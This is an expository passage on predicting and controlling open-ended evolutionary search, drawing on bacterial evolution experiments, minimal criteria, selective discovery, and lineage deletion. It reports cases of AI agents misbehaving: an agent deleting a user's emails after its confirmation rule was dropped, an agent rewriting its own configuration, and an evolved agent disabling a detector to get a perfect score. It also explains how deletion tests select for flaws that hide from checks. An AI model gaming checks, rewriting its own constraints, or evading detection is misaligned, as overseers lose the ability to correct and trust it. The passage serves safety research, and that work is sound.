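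Fitness here corresponds to the explicit incentives. If the same holds for artificial search, a designer can predict fairly well that the score will rise, but not how candidates will raise it or how they will behave in conditions the score doesn't cover, which are often the things the designer most needs to know. Two coding agents with equal benchmark scores could differ as much on other tasks as the bacteria do on other nutrients.

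The evolution of citrate use is the best-known exception to the general repeatability. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate and became several times larger. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability by the time of the review, despite its large advantage.

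The mutation may have been extremely rare but able to occur in any population at any time, or it may have been useful, or even possible, only after certain earlier mutations. To find out which, Blount and others revived bacteria from 16 points in that population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in total. The ability reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so something in their earlier history had made it more likely.

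Later work found that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor, but better glucose users would have outcompeted any cell that had it. The ability became harmful as the population adapted to glucose, then slightly useful again after further mutations. Selection could not have favoured those earlier mutations for their later effect on citrate use, so they were stepping stones in the sense used for novelty search.

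A designer who knows which rare outcome to aim for may be able to make it less rare. Another group obtained more citrate users from *E. coli*, but only with prolonged, intense selection for that ability.

In another experiment, researchers took a clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and fed them maltose, another sugar, for 1,000 generations. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at first, but their descendants quickly reached similar fitness. Blount and colleagues report that, across such experiments, selection is less able to erase differences between populations that have been apart for longer or in more distinct environments. That is a bad sign for steering open-ended search, which tries to keep its lineages as different as possible for as long as possible.

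### Steering living populations on purpose

People can use breeding to direct the products of an open-ended process after they have emerged. Ecoffet and colleagues cite dogs, which people bred from wolves, and foxes that became tame after only 30 generations of selection for tameness.

The foxes bred for tameness in a Siberian experiment also became a famous example of correlated response. Some of the tame animals had floppy ears, patchy coats or curly tails, which many accounts describe as by-products of selection for tameness alone. Lord and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the animals to fur farms in eastern Canada. They argued that the claim about by-products was overstated, as was the supposed set of domestication traits. If breeders had already shaped the founding foxes, it is hard to tell how much of the tame foxes'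 appearance came from the later selection for tameness.

The dispute is mainly about the side effects and does not cast doubt on the gain in tameness. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the trait under selection but much weaker evidence about the entries of G that connect it to other traits.

Results have been worse where people changed an ecosystem instead of choosing the parents in a closed population. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an attempt to increase honey production that led to "killer bees", and the release of cane toads in Australia, which did great ecological damage without affecting the problem the toads were meant to solve. A fox breeder chooses which animals reproduce, but once toads are released, the ecosystem determines which survive. A search with a fixed evaluator resembles breeding foxes, while a world of competing agents is closer to releasing toads.

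*Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution of microbes* (Lalejini et al., 2022) used simulated microbes to compare laboratory methods of choosing parents with methods from evolutionary computing when the goal was to improve several traits at once. Two methods that treat the traits as separate objectives generally beat the usual laboratory practice of breeding from the best population or the top 10%. The result still needs to be tested on living microbes.

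Iram and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the speed and trajectory of evolution with counterdiabatic driving*, adapted a technique from quantum physics to calculate how conditions such as a drug's concentration should change over time so that the mix of genotypes in a population follows a chosen path. The calculation requires a model of how fit each genotype is under each condition. Such a model may be possible for a drug-resistance problem with a short list of known mutations, but an open-ended search has no such list because most of its future candidates don't exist yet.

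### Forking a run

Ecoffet and colleagues propose applying the replay method to open-ended search. An experimenter would run a search for a fixed time, copy its whole state, and continue each copy with a different random seed. The spread in the copies' results would show how much the outcome can still vary from that point. Repeating this at several points would show when the outcome becomes largely fixed, much as experiments with revived frozen bacteria did for citrate use. This should be easier than reviving bacteria because a computer can save the exact state of a search.

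The same design could measure the effect of an incentive. Suppose ten forks continue as before and ten receive a bonus for the kind of product the designer wants. The first group yields an average of 20 such products per fork and the second 30, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group. The standard error of the difference is about 6.7, so a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance. With 40 forks in each group, the standard error falls to about 3.4, and the same gap would mean that the bonus very probably works.

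Even then, the designer has learned only the bonus's average effect. If the results follow a bell curve, a random fork with the bonus will do worse than a random fork without it about a third of the time. That is acceptable for someone who can run 40 forks and keep the best, but a designer limited to one run has much less control.

Two systems from 2026 provide partial evidence. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes an artificial world with no fitness score, where agents survive by meeting physical constraints, such as an energy cost that rises with genome size. In seven of twelve runs, each lasting 10,000 generations, evolution stayed active by Sharma's criterion, which requires enough genetic changes to persist for more than 500 generations. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be from about 30% to just over 80%.

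In every successful run, the complexity of the agents levelled off between 140 and 155 on Sharma's scale. This ceiling was predictable, even though it was hard to predict whether a run would stay active.

Genesis also has mechanisms that clearly affect whether evolution continues, though they give a designer no control over what it produces. One loosens or tightens the constraints to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable, and another brings back archived genotypes when novelty runs low. Without either one, the failure rate rose from about 42% to over 90%.

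A second experiment tested a change that Sharma expected to raise complexity above the ceiling. Agents could release a lasting chemical into their surroundings, which changed the environment their descendants lived in. In ten runs, the chemical worked normally. In ten sham runs, agents used the same energy but released nothing, to separate the chemical's effect from that of the energy use. After 50,000 generations, the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 and the other complexity measure was zero in both groups.

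The intervention therefore failed, which might have been harder to see without the sham runs. But the zeros are odd, because the same measure had reached at least 140 in the first experiment, and Sharma doesn't explain the difference. The second version of the world may have been too poor for any intervention to help. In early runs of a third version, which also protected new species from competition, the real and sham groups diverged, but those runs used only two seeds and lasted 500 generations.

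*TerraLingua* studies a richer world, in which language-model agents search for food, reproduce and leave written notes for each other. Outcomes differed between runs, and the researchers trace the differences to specific innovations and forms of organization. In one run, for example, agents used notes to order every agent to report to a command hub, then to declare independence, and later to threaten to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission.

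Such a history explains an outcome afterwards, but it doesn't establish that a particular note caused it. The bacterial replays gave stronger evidence of causation because researchers restarted evolution from before and after the critical period. A comparable test in TerraLingua would restore copies of the world from the moment before the first order appeared, delete the note in half of them, and see whether the struggle over command still developed.

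### Learning which incentives work

If researchers can measure how outcomes depend on incentives, a program might learn the relationship. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a controller to do this, so that it can turn an ideal objective into explicit incentives. In the two-trait example, inverting G gave the incentives directly. A trained controller would have no such formula and would have to learn by trying incentives on many runs and observing the results. Ecoffet and colleagues mention an artificial-life world as a possible setting, with the controller directing the breeding.

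Chip design is a similar case. A placement program decides where each component of a chip goes, and a routing program then draws the wires. Designers care about the finished result, including the length of the wires, congestion and signal timing. Routing takes too long to repeat at every step of placement, so the placement program minimizes a substitute that is faster to compute, usually an estimate of wire length plus a penalty for crowding. A placement can score well on this substitute and still route badly.

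In *CoEvoP&R*, Chen, Karri and colleagues (2026) evolve the substitute formula. A language model writes a new formula, including rules for changing its weights as placement proceeds, and the placement program minimizes it. The system runs tests that need little compute on every valid formula, estimates timing for some, and performs actual routing for a selected few. It stores the results in a MAP-Elites archive and uses them in later prompts.

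On eight chip designs with three seeds each, the evolved formulas reduced average wire length after routing by 16.9% and congestion by 36.7%, compared with the placement program's original formula. When the search had no access to the design used for testing, the reductions were 13.2% and 31.4%. On eight designs from a different family, the best formula reduced wire length by 2.9% and congestion by 18.6% without further evolution, while formulas evolved directly for those designs reduced them by 5.4% and 23.2%. The effect of an evolved formula on new problems was therefore partly predictable, but it shrank as the problems became less familiar.

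The system performed better with feedback from the finished result. In a test on four designs, the full system cut wire length by 20.5% and congestion by 45.0%. When it selected formulas using only the low-compute placement measures, the reductions were 9.4% and 15.4%.

This is close to what the proposed controller would do, because the ideal objective is explicit and the system searches for incentives that achieve it. But the process it controls is not open-ended. The placement program is an ordinary optimizer that arranges a given set of components, and the final measures never change. It has no lineages that diverge over thousands of generations and can't invent a new kind of product.

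Testing incentives would also be more expensive in an open-ended search, because each trial would be a whole run. The four-design test needed only 24 routing evaluations and 32 hours on a graphics processor. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000, so 24 trials would cost $528,000, or about $4.75 million under Taylor and Hallam's rule of nine runs per trial. Starting every trial from the same saved archive could cost much less, but the controller might then learn incentives that work only from that starting point.

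## Forbidding outcomes and changing course during a run

A designer who can't predict where a search will go may still be able to forbid some outcomes in advance and correct the search when it goes wrong. Correcting a single RL agent usually means editing the reward or the environment and training again. An open-ended search has many lineages, a store of earlier candidates and sometimes a changing environment, and a correction may have to reach all of them.

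### Requirements every parent must meet

The simplest way to forbid something is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet to reproduce. Lehman and Stanley added one to novelty search in 2010 to stop robots from wandering out of mazes with missing outer walls. Only robots that stayed inside could reproduce. In two maze experiments, novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than pure novelty search or fitness search.

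A minimal criterion doesn't rank the candidates that pass. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, compare evolution under such a rule to a tinkerer who keeps finding new ways to do the same thing. A stepping stone that passes can survive without a high score, but the search loses any that fail, however useful their descendants might have been. This loss occurred in two of the mazes that Gomes and colleagues used.

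The search also needs at least one candidate in the first population to pass, or the run ends immediately. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, therefore ran a separate novelty search to find the first creature for their artificial world, Chromaria.

### How strict should the criterion be?

Chromaria's creatures are coloured shapes that move around a flat world. Each has a neural network that senses the colours beneath and just ahead of it. To reproduce, a creature must move away from its birthplace and plant itself where the colours around it match its own. It gets one attempt. Every creature that succeeds eventually has offspring, so there is no fitness score. At first only the colourful border is suitable, but planted bodies stay permanently, and later creatures can plant on their colours.

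Soros and Stanley propose that open-ended evolution needs four things:

- a minimal criterion that isn't trivial
- new individuals that create new ways to meet it
- individuals that choose for themselves where and how to interact with the world
- bodies and brains with no fixed limit on their complexity

One experiment tested the need for new opportunities by making planted bodies invisible to other creatures in ten runs and leaving another ten unchanged. The population spread and diversified in every unchanged run and in none of the others. The creatures' paths also varied more in the unchanged runs, by a factor of 2.5 in one version of the world and 3.4 in another. The criterion was the same throughout, so a good criterion isn't enough if new ways to meet it stop appearing.

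Soros and colleagues then varied how closely a creature had to match its surroundings. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days. They sorted the creatures' colourings into 216 bins and counted how many bins each run filled:

| Required match | Runs | Average bins filled | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Little change from the first creature |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
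| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviours |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | Creatures lost the ability to plant |

The strictest criterion stopped almost all exploration because creatures could differ only slightly from the two-coloured ancestor. Yet the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled during the runs at all three levels of strictness. A population can achieve a high pass rate by staying close to what already works, so a designer also has to track variety to judge whether a criterion is loose enough.

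Variety alone can also mislead, because the runs without a criterion filled every bin before their creatures stopped planting altogether. The criterion was the only form of selection in Chromaria, so without it every creature reproduced regardless of what it did, and one would expect behaviour to decay. Soros and colleagues take this collapse as confirmation that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. The result shows that this world needs some kind of selection, but the experiment didn't compare a minimal criterion with a fitness score.

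*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) offers some support from another kind of world. Its predators can reproduce only after catching prey, while its prey reproduce if they are near a predator when it dies. The researchers conclude that open-ended evolution depended on requiring an explicit behaviour, catching prey. They caution that the prey also didn't age, and that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

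### Criteria that two populations set for each other

A designer who fixes a criterion by hand has to guess how strict to make it. In minimal criterion coevolution, two populations set that strictness for each other. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with agents that navigate them. As Wang and colleagues explain, each agent must solve at least one maze, and each maze must be solved by at least one agent. The method needs no novelty score, behaviour descriptor or archive, yet a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes.

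Both populations could meet these criteria by settling on easy mazes. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) reports on a talk in which Stanley recommended limiting resources as a remedy. For example, if one maze can qualify only five agents, a sixth agent that solves it has to solve a different maze to reproduce. In Stanley's simulation, such limits led to more diverse and more difficult mazes.

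These criteria rule out mazes that no agent can solve and agents that can't solve any maze. They don't let a designer ask for a particular maze, so they have the same limitation as POET's difficulty filter. Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety constraints to minimal criterion coevolution, so that a maze might have to be both solvable and free of some hazard. Each added condition shrinks the set of possible parents, and exploration can stop quickly when that set becomes too small, as it did in Chromaria.

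### Avoiding forbidden candidates altogether

A minimal criterion usually takes effect after evaluation, when a candidate that fails it gets no offspring. This is enough when the evaluation is harmless, but by then a real robot may have broken itself, and a program with network access may have sent something out. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term selective discovery for the harder problem of finding desirable candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one.

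They propose two benchmarks. In one, MAP-Elites receives lists of wanted and forbidden niches. It has to choose which niches to favour as parents so that it finds high-scoring candidates for the wanted niches without ever discovering one for a forbidden niche. In the other, novelty search has to discover as many robot policies as possible without evaluating any that crash into a wall.

The MAP-Elites benchmark is more lenient because it allows weak candidates in forbidden niches. That would suit a search where only a highly effective product is dangerous. The wall benchmark allows no violations at all, which is very demanding over a long run. Suppose each evaluated candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being forbidden, independently of the others. The chance of none in 100,000 evaluations is

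(1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%

On average, the run would evaluate ten forbidden candidates. For a 95% chance of evaluating none, the designer needs a violation rate of about 1 in 2 million. Confirming a rate this low with 95% confidence takes almost 6 million test evaluations without a violation. That is nearly 60 times the length of the run, and the tests would have to be harmless.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 already requires a fairly good filter. If 1% of proposed candidates are forbidden and a program catches 99% of these before evaluation, about 1 in 10,000 candidates still gets through. In an evolutionary search, violations tend to cluster because children resemble their parents. For the same average rate, clustering makes a clean run more likely, but a run that goes wrong will contain more violations.

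Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a search might use the relationships between niches to direct its effort safely, for example by staying away from the neighbours of forbidden niches. But a forbidden niche may contain a stepping stone. In the ten-bit trap described earlier, the archive has one niche for each number of ones, and mutation normally flips one bit. If strings with seven ones are forbidden, the search can't get from six ones to eight, and never finds the solution with ten.

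Now suppose that one mutation in ten flips two random bits. A parent with six ones then produces a child with eight ones with probability

0.1 × (4/10) × (3/9) ≈ 0.013

With at most seven niches filled, the search needs up to about 525 children on average to cross the gap. Without the ban, one-bit mutations cross it in at most about 49. If strings with eight ones are also forbidden, even two-bit mutations can't cross it. The filter in this example is exact because a program can count the ones in a string before evaluating it. A less exact filter would also reject some harmless candidates, probably including many of the most unusual.

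Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviours that people know to be safe. They also propose a budget for how much each new artifact may differ from the one before it. If the set of known safe behaviours never grows, the first limit stops the search from ever going far, and the search eventually runs out of novelty. If every approved candidate joins the set, the first limit, like the second, restricts only single steps. A search that moves at most 0.01 units at a time can still end up 10 units away after 1,000 steps. A step limit gives people time to check what is happening, and it protects them only if they do.

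### Safety that lapses over time

A search that stays within its limits today may not do so tomorrow. Sheth and colleagues write h(A) for the harm an artifact A would cause, and Mₜ for what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of an artifact A that appears after time t is

Rₜ(A) = E[ h(A) | Mₜ ]

The artifact counts as acceptably safe if this risk is at most a limit ε. A safety certificate fails if an artifact from time t′ is within the limit but an artifact from a later time t* is not:

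Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε, with t < t′ < t*

With a limit of 0.01, for example, the next program might pass with an estimated risk of 0.002, but we couldn't infer from this that a program from the following month would also pass, since its estimated risk might be 0.03.

This condition defines a failure without showing that it must occur. A puzzle generator, for example, could surprise people forever without causing harm. The formula also bases both risks on the observer's knowledge at the same time t, so taken literally, it describes an observer who can already estimate that the later artifact will be too risky. An artifact is more worrying if its risk looks acceptable at time t but turns out to be high once the observer knows more.

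A limit on each artifact's risk doesn't limit their combined risk. If every artifact has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident among 1,000 artifacts is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an average risk of about 0.001% per artifact. A designer therefore needs a risk limit for the whole run, and has to revise the estimate of total risk as new kinds of artifacts appear.

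Sheth and colleagues describe two reported cases in which the safeguard disappeared or changed. An OpenClaw agent had an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software that condensed its history dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

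Neither case involved an evolutionary search, and two incidents are too few to show how often such failures happen. But in both, the constraint was stored where the system could lose or rewrite it. A search that evolves agents has the same weakness if mutation can change the code that contains its constraints. The search program can avoid this by applying the constraints to every new candidate from outside the evolved code, though someone still has to notice when new kinds of candidates make those constraints inadequate.

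### What a new objective requires of an archive

When designers change the reward of a single RL agent, they can keep training its one policy, even though the old reward has shaped its behavior. An archive, by contrast, may hold hundreds of candidates that the search selected and scored under the old objective.

Suppose an archive keeps the robot that travels farthest in each niche, and the designer now wants robots that travel far for the energy they use. If the system applies the new formula only to new robots, a stored robot with an old score of 12 metres will outrank all of them, because the new scores range from 0 to 2. The designer has to re-score the stored robots, which takes only arithmetic if the search recorded energy use from the start. Otherwise, every stored robot has to run again.

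Re-scoring the archive can't recover candidates that the search has discarded. In one niche, robot A travelled 12 metres on 30 units of energy, and robot B travelled 11 metres on 10 units. The archive kept A and discarded B. Under the new objective, distance per unit of energy, A scores 0.4 and B would have scored 1.1. A designer who expects to change the objective should save discarded candidates outside the archive, which takes little storage when they are short programs. MOAE avoids part of this problem by keeping every candidate that no other candidate dominates, but only for objectives it already measures.

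A new objective may also need a new descriptor. If the grid sorted robots by body size and the designer now cares about gait, the search has to assign all its robots to new niches. Two robots from separate niches may end up in the same one, and the search would normally discard the worse one, even though it could have been a stepping stone. To reduce this risk, the search can keep the old archive alongside the new one and draw some parents from each until the new archive has filled. This slows the change of direction, since the effort used on parents from the old archive could have gone to the new target.

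Unlike a single policy, an archive also offers many starting points, and some may already be close to the new target. If the designer wants a robot that jumps, the archive may contain a hopper that was useless for covering distance, while a single policy trained for distance would have to be trained out of walking. Whether this advantage outweighs the extra computation of re-scoring depends on how well the old descriptor happens to match the new target.

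Ecoffet and colleagues also describe how people could intervene during a run by changing the incentives, stopping a problematic agent from causing harm, or continuing to breed the search's products by hand. Because such intervention takes a lot of human effort, they suggest testing whether the models of human preferences used to guide RL agents could also guide open-ended evolution.

### Removing a flawed ancestor's descendants

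A new score doesn't help when a candidate passes on a hidden flaw. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive made it possible to trace a perfect score to the edit that had disabled a detector. Finding the edit isn't enough, because by then the agent may have many descendants.

Suppose it has 30. Of these, 18 still have the flaw, and 12 have lost it through later edits. One of the 12 has also gained a useful new tool. The designer has several options:

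- Delete all 30. This removes the flaw from that branch, but also the tool.
- Test each descendant and delete those that fail. If the test catches each flawed agent with 90% probability, independently, the chance of catching all 18 is only 15%.
- Undo the flawed edit in every descendant and test the results. This works best when the edit is a separate piece of code that later changes don't depend on.
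- Restore the whole search from before the edit. If the flaw arose at iteration 20 and someone found it at iteration 80, this discards three-quarters of the run, and a rerun may not rediscover the tool.

Deleting the whole branch makes sense if missing a single flawed agent would be dangerous. If a missed flaw would only waste computing time, testing each agent makes more sense, and the designer can repeat the test later.

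Tracing ancestry is harder when lineages mix. With crossover, a candidate has two parents, four grandparents and up to 128 ancestors seven generations back. In a population of 100, some of these ancestors must be the same, so one early candidate may be an ancestor of nearly every current one. Deleting all its descendants could then empty the population, even though most of them inherited little from it. A language model that is given other programs as inspiration can also copy a flawed idea from a program that the system doesn't record as a parent.

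Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, studied a similar problem in PINSKY, an open-ended system that evolves game levels and agents. They built evolutionary trees and tracked when an agent's policy moved from one branch to another. Such transfers were rare but crucial to the system's success. A designer could isolate branches to keep a flaw from spreading, but this would also stop the transfers the search depends on. Recording every transfer is a better precaution, since it adds little overhead and shows which other branches to check for the flaw.

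Even a complete family tree does not record effects that pass through the environment. In Chromaria, creatures' planted bodies remain in the world after the creatures have left the breeding population. If the designer removed a lineage from that population, its colours would stay on the ground, and other creatures could keep planting on them. To undo the lineage's influence, the designer would also have to remove the bodies, which might leave some unrelated creatures with nowhere to plant.

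Sheth and colleagues argue that such chains of effects make open-ended systems hard to trace, because a small early change can alter everything that follows. A record of parents shows where a piece of code came from, but not which ancestor caused a behaviour. To find that out, the designer would have to rerun the search several times without the suspected ancestor.

A single trained policy isn't necessarily easier to repair. Training may have mixed the effects of thousands of episodes in the same network weights, and there is no separate ancestor to delete. Designers usually go back to a saved version or train further. When each candidate is a readable program and the search has recorded every edit, they can sometimes make a more precise correction than they could with a neural network.

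### What controllable single agents assume

Hughes and colleagues hoped that research on keeping individual agents controllable could be extended to open-ended systems. Much of that research depends on assumptions about a single decision-making agent. In the off-switch game, a simple example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

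Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case applies and decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so a robot with the same objective as the person should wait. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than the value of acting at once when e exceeds 40%.

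Inverse reward design, another 2017 method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. An agent that meets something new, such as a river on a course designed for stumps, should then be uncertain about its goal and act cautiously. Carey and Everitt's 2023 paper *Human Control* formally defines shutdown instructability. Roughly, the agent must obey an instruction to shut down without undermining the person's ability to give that instruction when it is needed.

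Three of the assumptions behind this work may fail in an open-ended search. The off-switch game assumes that an agent weighs its options and cares about the person's interests. A population makes no such decision, and selection can favour a trait that no individual agent would choose. Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward is informative, but an explicit incentive to be novel or to reproduce reveals very little about what the designer wants from the search. The work also assumes that shutting down an agent ends its behaviour, but the same behaviour can continue in the agent's relatives.

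Some of the work may still apply. A designer could require every evolved agent to pass a test of shutdown behaviour before it can reproduce, making controllability a minimal criterion. A designer can also stop an entire search by ending the program that runs it, as long as the agents can't act outside that program. Removing some agents while the rest continue to evolve is much harder.

### Selection for surviving deletion

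Repeated deletion is a form of selection. Suppose a designer's test deletes 10% of ordinary agents in each generation, but only 5.5% of agents with a certain variant. The variant might make a flaw harder to detect, or it might produce code that the test analyzes poorly. If both kinds otherwise reproduce equally well, the ratio of variant to ordinary agents grows by 5% per generation, because their survival rates are 0.945 and 0.900 (0.945/0.900 = 1.05).

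Each generation multiplies the ratio of variants to other agents by 1.05. If the variant starts at 1% of the population, that ratio is 1 to 99. It reaches 1 to 1 after n generations, where

n = ln(99)/ln(1.05) ≈ 94

So the variant makes up half the population after about 94 generations, although no agent has a goal of surviving or a representation of deletion. With a relative advantage of only 1%, reaching half would take about 462 generations.

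The calculation leaves out chance. In a population of 100, the variant begins as a single agent, and under a standard model of reproduction it has only about a 10% chance of taking over. In a population of 10,000, it begins with 100 copies and almost certainly takes over. A small population therefore gives some protection, but a long search may produce the variant many times. A reproductive disadvantage can also slow the variant's spread. If it has 2% fewer offspring, its relative growth falls to about 1.029, and it needs about 161 generations to reach half the population.

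One possible response is to make deletion independent of behaviour. Similarly, when Chromaria's breeding population is full, it removes the oldest parent, whatever that parent does. If every agent has the same 10% chance of deletion, the growth ratio is 1 and the variant gains no advantage.

Random deletion is useful for making room in the population, but it doesn't correct flaws. If 10% of the agents have a flaw, an expected 10% will still have it afterward. To reduce that share, the designer has to test for the flaw and delete the agents that fail at a higher rate, which favors any variant that keeps a flawed agent from being recognized.

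A stricter test removes more flawed agents, but it also selects more strongly for hidden flaws. Suppose 10 of 1,000 flawed agents have a flaw that is hard to see. In each generation, the designer deletes half of the agents with visible flaws and 5% of those with hidden ones. Ignoring new births, about 8 agents with visible flaws and 7 with hidden ones remain after seven generations. The test has removed all but about 15 of the flawed agents, but nearly half of those left have a flaw it rarely finds, compared with 1% at the start.

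A designer can weaken this effect without giving up targeted deletion. With the rates in the first example, a single round of deletion raises the variant from 1% to only 1.05%, so an occasional thorough check creates less selection than a weak one in every generation. The designer can also reserve one test that doesn't affect reproduction and use it to measure whether hidden flaws are becoming more common. If this test finds a flawed ancestor, the designer can delete the whole branch, including descendants that hide the flaw well. This also removes stepping stones, and each deletion based on the reserved test makes that test part of the selection.

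Training a single agent can create a similar pressure, since a penalty for detected misbehaviour may teach the agent to avoid detection. But the designer can end training and study a policy that no longer changes. An open-ended search keeps producing variants for as long as it runs, so lineages that escape deletion through any consistent weakness in the deletion rule keep that advantage.
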